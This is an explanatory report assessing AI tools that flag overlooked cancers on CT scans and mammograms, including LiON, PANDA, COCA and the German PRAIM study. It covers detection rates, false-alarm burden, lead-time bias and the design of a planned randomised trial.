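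It is unclear whether the metastasis was the spot the doctor took for a calcification or a different one nearby. If it was the same spot, the doctor saw it but misjudged it, and LiON gave a reason to look again. Neither account mentions a biopsy or later scan confirming the diagnosis, or how the patient fared. The case illustrates how a safety net can work, but it can't show that the patient lived longer because of it. Chemotherapy seldom cures bladder cancer that has spread to the liver, so the benefit depends on whether starting it sooner helps.

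### What it means to find a tumour of 1 cm

The malignant lesions averaged about 1 cm in diameter, around the size at which radiologists begin to miss many metastases. *Limited detection of small (≤ 10 mm) colorectal liver metastasis* compared radiologists' routine preoperative CT reports on 211 bowel-cancer patients with what pathologists later found in the liver tissue removed in surgery.

| Diameter of metastasis | Share in the CT report |
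|---|---|
| 1 to 5 mm | 8% |
| 6 to 10 mm | 55% |
| 11 to 15 mm | 91% |
| 16 to 20 mm | 95% |
| Over 20 mm | 100% |

At least 79 of the 96 metastases missing from the reports measured 10 mm or less, even though the patients were about to have liver surgery and their radiologists had every reason to search carefully. LiON's finds are therefore the size one would expect of genuine misses. Their size also suggests that Shengjing's radiologists did not make gross errors, since many radiologists elsewhere would have missed the same tumours.

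Earlier software has struggled with tumours this small. *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a model that found only 56.5% of liver metastases under 1 cm and produced 3.7 times as many false positives as radiologists. Another model helped radiologists distinguish metastases from haemangiomas when the lesions measured 10 to 30 mm, raising their AUC from 0.851 to 0.879, but gave no significant help with smaller ones. If LiON's 15 finds are correct, it is useful for tumours of a size that those models handled poorly.

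The other two traits that DAMO's engineers mention are low contrast and unusual position. Position also seemed to matter for the software from IBM Watson Health and Guerbet, which researchers in Kyoto tested on overlooked metastases. Hall reports that it missed metastases touching the large hepatic veins, and the researchers suspected it worked best on tumours surrounded by liver tissue. The descriptions of LiON suggest that it can find some awkwardly placed tumours, but no published breakdown shows how many such tumours it misses.

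### How often the safety net caught something

Dividing the counts by the 10,333 patients gives a rough estimate of the rates a similar hospital might expect. The rates and intervals below were calculated for this report and do not appear in the abstract.

| | Count | One per | Per 1,000 patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked lesions of any kind | 51 | 203 patients | 4.9 | 3.7 to 6.5 |
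| Overlooked malignant lesions | 15 | 689 patients | 1.45 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Immediate treatment changes | 4 | 2,583 patients | 0.39 | 0.1 to 1.0 |

The intervals come from modelling each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare, independent events. For the malignant lesions, the limits are true averages of 8.4 and 24.7 per 10,333 patients. A true average of 8.4 would produce 15 or more lesions only 2.5% of the time, and a true average of 24.7 would produce 15 or fewer equally rarely. Several lesions in one patient would not be independent, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

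The interval for treatment changes runs from about one in 1,000 patients to one in 9,500. A second trial of the same size could easily record one treatment change or ten, even if LiON and the hospital were the same.

The trial collected its main data over 59 days. If Shengjing kept finding missed malignant lesions at that pace, it would find about 90 a year. That is a substantial number for one hospital, but the rate may fall as radiologists learn from the tumours they missed. It may also be lower at hospitals that treat fewer cancer patients, because fewer of their patients would have metastases.

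### The missing number of alarms

The abstract gives the number of tumours found but not how many disagreements the senior radiologist had to review to find them, which makes it impossible to calculate the workload per tumour. According to Biotech Hunter, the team planned to document every disagreement and its outcome, so the figure should exist.

The possible range is wide. Suppose about 10,000 of the patients had no cancer and each false alarm takes five minutes to review.

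| False-alarm rate | False alarms | False alarms per malignant lesion found | Review time per malignant lesion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 7 | About half an hour |
| 5% | 500 | 33 | Just under 3 hours |
| 10% | 1,000 | 67 | About 5½ hours |

Most hospitals would probably think finding a hidden cancer is worth half an hour of a specialist's time. Five and a half hours is harder to justify where senior radiologists are scarce, because they could spend that time checking other scans. The table leaves out cases where the radiologist suspected cancer and LiON did not. It also counts false alarms that needed no review because the radiologist had also suspected the same spot.

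According to Hall, the software in the Kyoto test made an average of 0.48 false marks per patient. Among 10,333 patients, the same rate would produce nearly 5,000 false marks, or about 330 for each of the 15 malignant lesions. LiON should do much better, because the Kyoto software only detected lesions and did not judge whether they were malignant. But a hospital deciding whether to buy LiON would need to know its actual number of false marks.

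### When someone would have found the tumour anyway

The benefit of catching an overlooked tumour depends partly on how long it would otherwise have gone undetected. That depends on how fast the tumour grows and when the patient would have had their next scan.

Doctors usually measure growth by the volume doubling time, the number of days in which a tumour doubles in volume. Because volume rises with the cube of diameter, each doubling makes the tumour only 26% wider. If growth is steady, then

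$$d(t) = d_0 \times 2^{\,t/(3T)}$$

where $d_0$ is the starting diameter, $t$ the time that has passed and $T$ the doubling time.

Tumour doubling times vary widely. *Analysis of inter-patient variations in tumour growth rate* cites a study of 16 untreated hepatocellular carcinomas whose doubling times averaged 127 days and ranged from 17.5 to 541 days. The smaller tumours tended to grow faster. *Tumor Doubling Time Using CT Volumetric Segmentation in Metastatic Adrenocortical Carcinoma* found a doubling time of 27 days for liver metastases from a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, based on 11 lesions in five patients. Neither study covers metastases from bowel cancer, which are more common, but together they give a plausible range for a tumour that starts at 1 cm.

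| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | Time to reach 3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 days | 22 mm | 47 mm | 4 months |
| 127 days | 12 mm | 14 mm | 20 months |
| 541 days | 10 mm | 11 mm | 7 years |

A tumour with the average doubling time would still be small six months later, but it would be easier to see, since radiologists report about nine in ten metastases between 11 and 15 mm. For a patient who has a scan every few months, LiON might therefore bring the diagnosis forward by only one scan. *Preoperative CT versus diffusion weighted magnetic resonance imaging of the liver* gives an example of a metastasis that readers missed on a rectal-cancer patient's first CT and MRI scans and that appeared on another CT scan after five months of treatment.

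Many patients wait longer for their next scan. In the COLOFOL trial, doctors followed up one group of bowel-cancer patients with CT scans at 12 and 36 months after surgery. Swedish guidelines adopted that schedule in 2016. If a radiologist missed a metastasis on the 12-month scan, the next scheduled scan was two years away. Someone scanned for a kidney stone may have no follow-up planned at all. If these patients have a missed tumour, they have the most to gain from a second reading.

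### The case for finding metastases while they are small

Doctors can sometimes cure bowel cancer that has spread to the liver by removing or destroying every metastasis. This is much more practical when the tumours are few and small. In thermal ablation, a doctor inserts a needle into the tumour and heats the tissue until the cells die, which spares the patient a major operation.

*Thermal ablation versus surgical resection of small-size colorectal liver metastases (COLLISION)* (2025) compared thermal ablation with surgery in 296 patients at 14 European centres. Each patient had up to ten metastases no larger than 3 cm and no cancer outside the liver. Side effects and complications occurred in 19% of the ablation group and 46% of the surgery group. Three patients died from the surgery and none from the ablation.

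Survival was similar, with a hazard ratio of 1.05, meaning the death rate was about 5% higher in the ablation group than in the surgery group. The confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.58, well past the limit of 1.30 that the researchers set for calling ablation no worse than surgery. They stopped the trial early because they estimated a 90.5% chance that it would eventually meet that limit. Medtronic-Covidien, a maker of ablation equipment, paid for the study.

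Ablation may work even better on very small tumours. *A Contemporary Review of Resectability and Treatment Strategies for Colorectal Liver Metastases* cites an analysis of 416 ablated tumours in which 10.9% grew back at the same place within two years. The figure was 6.8% for tumours of 10 mm or less and rose progressively for those over 20 mm. Tumours just under the liver's surface were more likely to grow back. Radiologists are also more likely to overlook metastases there, so some of the tumours LiON found may be harder to treat than their size suggests.

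These results support treating metastases before they grow large, but they do not show that a few months' delay does harm. COLLISION compared two treatments for small tumours and, as *Disappearing Colorectal Liver Metastases* points out, did not study the timing of treatment. By the growth figures above, an average 1 cm tumour would stay under COLLISION's 3 cm limit for more than a year and a half. A fast-growing one could pass that limit in four months, but cancers that grow this quickly have often already spread elsewhere.

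Finding every metastasis also helps surgeons choose the right operation. A surgeon who removes one liver metastasis and leaves another has put the patient through major surgery without removing the disease. In pancreatic cancer, a single liver metastasis usually means that surgeons will not remove the pancreas, because the operation is dangerous and no longer offers a realistic chance of a cure. Finding the metastasis before the operation therefore benefits the patient even if it doesn't lengthen life, and regardless of how fast the tumour grows.

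### The evidence from closer follow-up

The best evidence on whether finding metastases sooner saves lives comes from trials in which researchers randomly assigned patients to more or fewer check-ups after bowel-cancer surgery and compared how many died. An extra scan differs from a second reading of an existing scan, but both are meant to help by finding a returning cancer while doctors can still treat it.

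COLOFOL is one of the largest of these trials. Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and colleagues (2024), in *More vs Less Frequent Follow-Up Testing and 10-Year Mortality*, followed 2,456 of its patients in Denmark and Sweden for up to ten years. One group had CT scans and blood tests five times in the first three years, and the other had them twice. By the end, 27.1% of the first group and 28.4% of the second had died, including 15.6% and 16.0% who died of bowel cancer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

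The British FACS trial of 1,202 patients found no benefit either. Sørensen and colleagues report that 18.2% of patients who had regular CT scans died, compared with 15.9% of those who had minimal scanning.

These trials don't rule out a worthwhile benefit, because most of the patients never had a recurrence for doctors to find. In COLOFOL's less frequent group, 16.0% died of bowel cancer within ten years. If closer follow-up had saved one in ten of those who died, the death rate would have fallen by 1.6 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed an effect of that size, because the confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.5 points in favour of fewer tests to 3.3 points in favour of more. A very large benefit is unlikely, since saving one in four would have lowered the rate by four points, which is outside that interval.

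Reviews that combine the trials have reached different conclusions. *An Evidence-Based Guideline for Surveillance of Patients after Curative Treatment* summarises a 2019 Cochrane review, which found a hazard ratio for death of 0.91 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.04). Sørensen and colleagues translate this into about 24 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, although the true effect could range from 60 fewer to nine more. Zhao, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Intensive follow-up strategies after radical surgery for nonmetastatic colorectal cancer*, combined 17 trials with 8,039 patients and found a significant improvement in survival.

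Some of the favourable evidence is old. *Meta-analysis of colorectal cancer follow-up after potentially curative resection* describes a 2002 review of five trials from the 1990s, in which closer follow-up detected recurrences an average of 8.5 months earlier and lowered the risk of death by 19%. Later large trials have been less encouraging. Treatment has improved since COLOFOL enrolled its patients between 2006 and 2010. That could make early detection more valuable, because doctors can treat small tumours better, or less valuable, because they can also treat larger ones better.

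Earlier detection probably saves a small number of bowel-cancer patients. For a patient with frequent scans, LiON would bring detection forward by less than eight months. Even an average gain of eight months has had so little effect on survival that trials with thousands of patients have had conflicting results on whether there is any.

### When the treatment is chemotherapy

The evidence is weaker for patients whose metastases need drug treatment, as in the bladder-cancer case. The closest large trial concerned ovarian cancer. A blood marker called CA125 often rises several months before a relapse causes symptoms, and *Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer (MRC OV05/EORTC 55955)* (2010) tested whether starting treatment at that point would help. Women in remission had their CA125 measured every three months.

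When the marker reached twice the normal limit, the researchers randomly assigned the women to start chemotherapy as soon as possible or to wait for signs or symptoms of relapse. ecancer's *Earlier chemotherapy treatment shows no survival benefit or better qol* reports that 186 of the 265 women in the early group died during a median follow-up of almost five years, compared with 184 of the 264 who waited. Early treatment did not improve quality of life either.

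Without random assignment, the early group could have appeared to do better only because doctors started counting their survival sooner. If a woman dies two years after her symptoms begin, but a blood test led to her diagnosis six months before them, her survival after diagnosis is two and a half years, even though she lived no longer. This effect, called lead-time bias, would affect any comparison of survival between LiON's 15 patients and patients whose doctors found their metastases later.

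The ovarian trial is only a rough guide to the LiON patients. It used a blood marker rather than a scan, and older drugs. A patient with a small metastasis from another cancer may also be able to have surgery or ablation. Still, the trial is a good reason not to assume that the bladder-cancer patient gained time by starting chemotherapy sooner.

### What the extra alarms could cost patients

A second reading has one clear advantage over closer follow-up: the patient has already had the scan. The patient needs no extra visit, dye or radiation unless the reviewer decides that a spot needs investigation. Hospitals already expect radiologists to report every suspicious tumour they can see, without requiring proof from a trial that each report lengthens a life. If LiON helps radiologists do this more reliably, that can reasonably be counted as better care, even if its effect on survival is small.

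The main harm would come from following up lesions that turn out to be benign. Schön and colleagues note that radiologists often can't distinguish small metastases from benign lesions without another scan or a different method such as MRI. Someone with a history of cancer may then spend weeks fearing that it has returned. Some patients will need a biopsy, which carries a small risk of bleeding, and a few may have treatment they did not need. The Cochrane review gives some idea of how detection can lead to intervention, since patients with closer follow-up had about twice as many operations for recurrence, without a clear gain in survival.

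The abstract does not report how many extra MRI scans or biopsies LiON's alarms led to, or how many of them were for the 36 lesions that were not malignant. Raising the score at which LiON flags a patient would reduce the number of these tests, but small, faint malignant tumours would probably be the first to be missed, because they are likely to get the lowest scores.

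## Similar tools in routine hospital use

Chinese hospitals have run PANDA, DAMO's model for pancreatic cancer, on hundreds of thousands of scans. Counts of how many alarms doctors had to check exist for PANDA, but the LiON abstract does not give one for LiON. PANDA reads non-contrast CT scans that doctors ordered for another reason, such as a cough or an annual check-up. Doctors call this opportunistic screening, which means checking a scan the patient was having anyway for a disease that nobody suspected.

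### PANDA's 31 missed lesions

In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained PANDA on scans from 3,208 patients at one centre in Shanghai. Early pancreatic tumours barely show without contrast dye, so a radiologist outlined each tumour on the patient's contrast-enhanced scan, and software transferred the outline to their non-contrast scan. The team then ran PANDA on stored scans from 20,530 consecutive patients and compared its results with the diagnoses doctors had made at the time. PANDA found 31 lesions that the doctors had missed.

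| Type of lesion | Number |
|---|---|
| Ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common and deadliest pancreatic cancer | 2 |
| Neuroendocrine tumour, a rarer and usually slower cancer | 2 |
| Cancer that had spread from elsewhere | 1 |
| Mucus-producing growths that can turn into cancer | 3 |
| Tumour beside the pancreas | 1 |
| Pancreatitis (inflammation) | 6 |
| Cysts and similar benign lesions | 16 |

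Five of the 31 were cancers, or one per 4,100 patients. The LiON trial found one missed malignant lesion per 689 patients, but all its patients had been given a detailed scan with dye, and some already had cancer.

Because the study used old scans, most of the patients gained nothing from it. In the first group of 16,420, doctors had already found eight of the 26 missed lesions before the researchers ran PANDA, including the one ductal adenocarcinoma. The team invited the other patients for an MRI scan, but this was during the Covid-19 pandemic and only one came. Surgeons removed a 1.5 cm neuroendocrine tumour from that patient, the only one in the study who had curative treatment, according to Cao and colleagues. *AI in China spots cancers doctors might have missed* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a higher figure of two cancers cured by surgery.

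PANDA's often-quoted specificity of 99.9% comes from an upgraded version tested on 4,110 patients, and it excludes alarms that pointed to other disease in or near the pancreas. The original version had a specificity of 99.0% for lesions of any kind, with 156 false alarms among the first 16,420 patients. About half of these pointed to real disease that a radiologist would want to know about. Radiologists could easily dismiss 70 of the other 76.

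### PANDA in Ningbo and Jiaxing

The Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China, began using PANDA in November 2024 as part of a clinical trial. Vivian Wang's *AI finding tumours that doctors might miss* reported the results up to the start of 2026, and 夏 gives a newer count from early August. 环球网's news report *嘉兴二院引入阿里达摩院AI筛查 半年确诊27例胰腺癌* gives figures for the first six months of use at a hospital in Jiaxing, in the same province.

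| Hospital | Scans | Pancreatic cancers | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo, to January 2026 | Over 180,000 | About 24 (14 early) | 7,500 |
| Ningbo, to August 2026 | Over 240,000 | 84 (43 early) | 2,900 |
| Jiaxing, first half-year | Over 90,000 | 27 | 3,300 |

The Ningbo total more than tripled while the number of scans rose by a third. If the hospital had counted the same way throughout, the last 60,000 scans would have produced about 60 cancers, or one per 1,000. PANDA is unlikely to have improved that much in seven months. The later total may include every cancer that PANDA flagged, including those doctors would have found anyway. *改写着『生死簿』* (郜 and 张, 2026), in the newspaper Xinmin Evening News, describes the earlier 24 as overlooked lesions. The later rate is also close to that of Jiaxing, which counted confirmed cancers.

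A cancer found with AI isn't necessarily one that doctors missed, and only the missed ones show what the software adds. In an early count from Ningbo, the AI found six early pancreatic cancers in 40,000 patients, but only two of the six were not visible in routine examinations (Qian, 2025, *Chinese Hospital Takes AI Leap, Detects Six Early Cases of Pancreatic Cancer*). Qian gives the hospital a slightly different name, so this may be another hospital in the city.

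The latest alert figures are from January. PANDA had issued alerts for about 1,400 scans, or one in 130, and doctors decided about 300 of them needed follow-up. For each cancer, there were roughly 58 alerts and 12 or 13 patients who needed more tests. The August update includes 38 operations intended to cure the patient but no figures for alerts or recalls.

Even the January figures may be incomplete, because some of the 300 may have cancers that nobody has confirmed. The hospital did not have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up. Zhu Kelei, the surgeon who leads the work, told Wang that some patients may also refuse to come back because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money. The Jiaxing patient in Xinhua's account nearly hung up, thinking the hospital's call was a scam.

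### Whether PANDA saved lives

"I think you can 100 per cent say AI saved their lives," Zhu told Wang. In Xinhua's report, Zhu said this only of "some of these patients". The narrower claim is quite plausible. Pancreatic cancer has a five-year survival rate of around 10%, mostly because doctors find it too late to operate, and patients have a much better chance if surgeons can remove the tumour early. But Ningbo had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these patients would otherwise have been diagnosed in time.

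Xia mentions a clinical trial in Shanghai in which 90% of the patients in the screened group were alive one year after diagnosis, against 49% of the control group. The article doesn't explain how the researchers formed the two groups. Lead-time bias could produce part of this gap.

Screening also tends to find slow-growing tumours, because they are visible for longer before they cause symptoms, an effect called length bias. The Ningbo patient at the start of Wang's report, a retired bricklayer, had a neuroendocrine tumour, as did the man in Jiaxing. Patients with such tumours often do well, but many would have done better than average even without screening.

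### What outside experts doubt

Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic who studies early diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, was mainly worried about false alarms. He wrote to Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo might have feared they had pancreatic cancer and gone through "expensive, invasive followup testing" only to learn that they were healthy. This is possible because about 275 of the 300 patients needing follow-up did not turn out to have pancreatic cancer. But some of them will have had pancreatitis or another condition worth treating, and others may never have come in for follow-up. The number who had invasive tests is unknown.

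Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon at the University of California San Diego, thought some of the tumours in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to a well-trained radiologist, but she still saw a use for PANDA in hospitals short of specialists. Similarly, junior doctors gained most from AI in the reading tests.

Several other experts doubted that scans without contrast dye could provide as much information as other imaging. DAMO's engineers had the same doubt at first. The business outlet LatePost (2026) reports in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* that Ling Zhang's team began with contrast-enhanced scans, then tried the model on the same patients' non-contrast scans. The model's ability to recognise tumours fell only slightly.

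The 2023 paper has stronger evidence. Cao and colleagues gave 15 specialists in pancreatic imaging contrast-enhanced scans of 291 patients, and gave PANDA only the non-contrast scans. PANDA's sensitivity for ductal adenocarcinoma was still 13 percentage points higher than the specialists' average. The scans came from the centre that had supplied the training data, and 60% of the patients had a pancreatic lesion, so the test differed considerably from ordinary practice. But it shows that non-contrast scans contain more information than most radiologists had assumed.

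Some of that information lies outside the tumour. A growth in the pancreas can block the duct that drains it, and the duct widens behind the blockage. LatePost describes a 75-year-old woman whose chest scan did not include the tumour. PANDA detected the widened duct, doctors called the woman back, and a contrast-enhanced scan showed a 1.8 cm lump, of which the cancerous part measured 1 mm.

### Screening people and checking scans

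PANDA and LiON both look for cancers that doctors have missed, but the chance that an alarm is correct differs between them because cancer is much more common among LiON's patients. The table shows the results a model with 90% sensitivity would give for 100,000 people in three settings. The first two cancer rates are from Cao and colleagues, and the third is a round number for patients having a detailed liver scan.

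| Setting | People with the cancer | True alarms | False alarms at 99% specificity | False alarms at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, adults in general | 13 | 12 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pancreatic cancer, the first 16,420 patients in the PANDA study | 268 | 241 | 997 | 100 |
| Liver cancer, detailed scans | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 95 |

Gang Jin, a pancreatic surgeon and one of PANDA's developers, did the calculation in the top row for 郜 and 张 and concluded that a large screening programme could not handle nearly 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 people. The team therefore worked to raise specificity to 99.9%. At that level, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Cao and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the share is below 5% for mammography and for CT screening for lung cancer, and ten follow-up examinations in Shanghai would cost less than $1,700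 in total. In Ningbo, about 8% of the patients who needed follow-up had cancer. This is close to the prediction, but it leaves out the nearly four fifths of alerts that doctors had already dismissed.

The bottom row's advantage is smaller than it looks, because doctors reading a scan for liver disease will already have reported most of the cancers, so most of the true alarms add nothing. Suppose doctors have reported 4,500 of the 5,000 cancers and the model finds half of the rest. At 99% specificity, the hospital gains 250 cancers for 950 false alarms, or about four false alarms per extra cancer. In the top row, nearly every true alarm is a gain because hardly anyone was looking for pancreatic cancer, but there are more than 80 false alarms for each one.

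A false alarm is also harder to resolve in screening. A reviewer can look at a spot LiON marks in several phases and may settle the matter in minutes, but may see nothing where PANDA marks one, because the scan has no dye. Kai Cao, a radiologist and first author of the PANDA paper, told 郜 and 张 that this causes radiologists great anxiety, because they must decide whether to phone someone who believes they are healthy. The team is now training software to turn a non-contrast scan into a simulated contrast-enhanced one, so that doctors can see what might have triggered the alert.

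### GRAPE and COCA

*AI-based large-scale screening of gastric cancer from noncontrast CT imaging* (2025) reports that GRAPE's developers trained it on 3,470 patients with stomach cancer and 3,250 without. A 2026 review, *Recent advances, comparative performance, and data requirements of artificial intelligence-assisted technologies*, summarises GRAPE's results on 78,593 consecutive scans from three hospitals. At the two regional hospitals, 24.5% and 17.7% of the people GRAPE classed as high-risk had stomach cancer.

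Another review, *Stratified management of residual gastric cancer risk after Helicobacter pylori eradication*, contrasts these rates with 1.16% for traditional screening, but the comparison overstates GRAPE's advantage. GRAPE's estimated specificity at the two hospitals was 95.1% and 86.1%, which is low for screening. Given those figures and its sensitivity, the published rates are possible only if about 2% to 3% of the people tested had stomach cancer, a far higher share than among healthy adults. In the general population, most of GRAPE's positive results would be false. The same review describes the tests as simulated, so the results show what GRAPE could have found, not what happened to patients. For example, GRAPE detected signs of stomach cancer in seven people on scans taken two to ten months before their diagnosis.

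COCA, the model for bowel cancer, has a much higher specificity. 环球网 reported in April 2026 that COCA had found five missed bowel cancers on the scans of about 27,000 people, with a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 99.8%. That specificity would mean about 54 false alarms, or about 11 for each missed cancer it found. AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 86.6% to 88.2% in real-world use.

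Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai (no relation to the news agency) has since started using COCA. By November 2026, it had helped doctors diagnose bowel cancer in 41 people without symptoms, all of whom had surgery, according to 财经网's *阿里肠癌AI上海新华医院试点，及时“扫到”41名无症状患者* (2026). One was a 48-year-old engineer who had a chest scan after a road accident. COCA detected a faint sign on the short stretch of bowel at the edge of the images, and the cancer had not yet spread. The site labels the article as company publicity, and it doesn't include the number of scans or alarms, so readers can't judge from the 41 cases how efficient the screening was.

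### LEAF, a trial of liver scans without dye

The LEAF model applies DAMO's non-contrast approach to the liver, a more difficult task than LiON's because many liver metastases are hard to see without dye. Zhejiang University's *LEAF (Liver Tumor dEtection And classiFication AI)* is a trial of the model on about 2,500 consecutive patients at the university's First Affiliated Hospital in Hangzhou. It began on 17 July 2026. A later copy of the trial's entry listed it as active but no longer recruiting on 15 September, with completion planned for 10 November.

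The LEAF trial focuses on people at high risk, including those with cirrhosis or cancer outside the liver, and excludes anyone already known to have a malignant liver tumour. The LiON trial had no such exclusion, so large, known tumours should inflate LEAF's results less than LiON's.

LEAF reads chest and abdominal scans as they come in, while radiologists report them as usual. If it flags a malignant tumour that the report doesn't mention, a committee of liver surgeons and radiologists reviews the case. If the committee considers the lesion suspicious, it tells the patient's doctor but doesn't pass on LEAF's result. The doctor then decides on further tests. The researchers keep a daily log of alerts, so they should be able to publish the number of alerts per cancer.

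The trial is too small to measure precisely how often LEAF finds overlooked tumours. At LiON's rate, it would find three or four. A trial of a newer pancreatic model in the same city is much larger. Zhejiang University's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model 'PANDAPro'* is due to include 100,000 patients and finish in August 2027.

### A comparison group: PRAIM in Germany

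None of the results from Ningbo, Jiaxing or Shanghai's Xinhua Hospital include a comparison group of patients scanned over the same period without AI. PRAIM, a German study of breast screening, does. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed more than 460,000 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, with or without AI software from Vara, a company that also took part in the research.

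The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and acted as a safety net for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert. As in the LiON trial, the radiologist formed an opinion first, but here the same radiologist reconsidered it immediately.

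The counts for the 260,739 women in the AI group are much more complete than LiON's:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Examinations suspicious enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women called back for tests as a result | 541 |
| Breast cancers diagnosed | 204 |

For each cancer found through the safety net, radiologists saw about 11 alerts and fewer than three women came back for tests. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all those in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, although the second radiologist might have caught a few. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

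The two groups are harder to compare because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to get quickly through the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the suspicious cases in the control group. The researchers had not expected this and changed their analysis to correct for it. They gave the most weight to examinations that were equally likely to be in either group, based on who read them and how the software had tagged them.

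| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same number of women called back. The raw figures also show more cancers detected with AI, but their call-back rate was clearly higher, so the call-back result depends entirely on the adjustment. The team tested the method on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found almost none. That is reassuring, but random assignment would have avoided the need to rely on adjustment.

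More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Overdiagnosis is less concerning for LiON, because a liver metastasis is already an advanced cancer. It could matter for PANDA, which also finds many cysts and growths that may never cause harm.

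The alarm rate can also change when software moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's mammography model, ran it at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care. The incoming data differed enough from the earlier test data that the team had to reset the alarm threshold. A hospital adopting LiON would probably need a similar trial period before relying on the alarm rate seen at Shengjing.

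### Which models have approval

The software in PRAIM already had the CE mark, which allows a company to sell a medical device in Europe. DAMO's models are at an earlier stage. In April 2025, Alibaba announced that the FDA had designated PANDA a "breakthrough device", which Xinhua describes as a first for medical AI from a Chinese technology company. The designation gives the developer a faster review and closer contact with the regulator, but it is not an approval, and the company still has to show that the device is safe and effective.

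China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, has a similar fast track for innovative devices. 赵 writes that DAMO's earlier models, PANDA, GRAPE and COCA, have entered it and also mentions the FDA designation, but does not specify which model has which status. 赵 mentions no approval, fast-track status or breakthrough designation for LiON, though readers could easily think the sentence includes it because the article turns to LiON immediately afterward. LiON's use at Shengjing was part of a registered trial, which does not require the model to be on the market.

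## Randomised trials of AI-assisted reading

In a randomised trial, chance decides which scans doctors read with the AI. The scans read without it show how many cancers doctors would have found on their own. If both groups are large, they should contain about the same number of hard-to-see tumours, so a clear difference in missed tumours is very likely due to the AI. The LiON trial had a single arm and therefore no comparison group.

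Comparing a hospital before and after it installs the software is easier than running a randomised trial, but the results can mislead. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* describes two such studies of AI for chest X-rays. At a Scottish site, the average wait for lung cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after AI was introduced. At another hospital, the wait between X-ray and CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6. But the Scottish site had also added a radiologist and administrative staff, and the other hospital had extensively redesigned its process, so it is unclear whether the software shortened either wait.

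### The follow-up trial at Shengjing

Shengjing Hospital has registered a randomised trial of AI-assisted liver CT, NCT07768085, with a planned 40,000 adults. Its start date was 17 August 2026, two days before the LiON paper came out, and it is due to finish on 31 December 2027. The copy of the entry on Tundra Space, last updated on the start date, gives the status as "not yet recruiting". The entry lists the trial as multicentre but gives Shengjing as the only location. It doesn't name the AI model, although LiON is the obvious candidate.

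The researchers will randomise "center-days", so on any day a hospital reads either all its eligible scans with AI or all of them without it. This is simpler than switching from patient to patient, and the same radiologists and scanners contribute to both groups.

On AI days, the first-line radiologist reads the scan unaided and saves an assessment. The software then displays each lesion's position, the probability that it is malignant and a suggested type, and warns the radiologist if the software is uncertain or has failed. The radiologist can revise the assessment or keep it, but must record whether they accept, reject or are unsure about each clinically important suggestion. The senior reviewer can see the original assessment, the AI's output and any changes. On control days, the department works as usual, including its routine senior review, with no AI and no later check triggered by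 AI.

In the first trial, a different, senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements. In this trial, the person who missed the tumour has to decide whether the software is right. That is quicker and needs fewer senior staff, but people may be reluctant to change an opinion they have just saved. A good result would support this method but would be weaker evidence on next-day checking.

The entry does not explain how the researchers will find missed tumours. This is hardest on control days, when nobody compares the reports with the AI's findings. The researchers could run the software on the control scans afterwards and have experts review the disagreements. But, as in the first trial, this would leave out tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed, including any that a radiologist missed on an AI day by trusting the software, which is one of the main harms that AI might cause.

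The researchers could instead wait and count the patients in both groups whose cancer is diagnosed later. This method doesn't depend on the software, but patients who join near the end of 2027 would have little follow-up, and some patients would be diagnosed at other hospitals. The researchers need to apply any method equally to both groups, or the group they search more thoroughly will appear to have more missed cancers.

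### Why "non-inferior" is a weaker claim than "fewer misses"

The trial's main question is whether AI-assisted reading is non-inferior to standard reading in missed "clinically significant" malignant lesions. Non-inferior means not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin. Let

$$R = \frac{\text{miss rate with AI}}{\text{miss rate without AI}}$$

With a margin of 20%, AI-assisted reading is non-inferior if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ is below 1.20. To show that AI reduces misses, the upper end has to be below 1.00. An interval from 0.70 to 1.15 would therefore show non-inferiority but not a reduction in misses.

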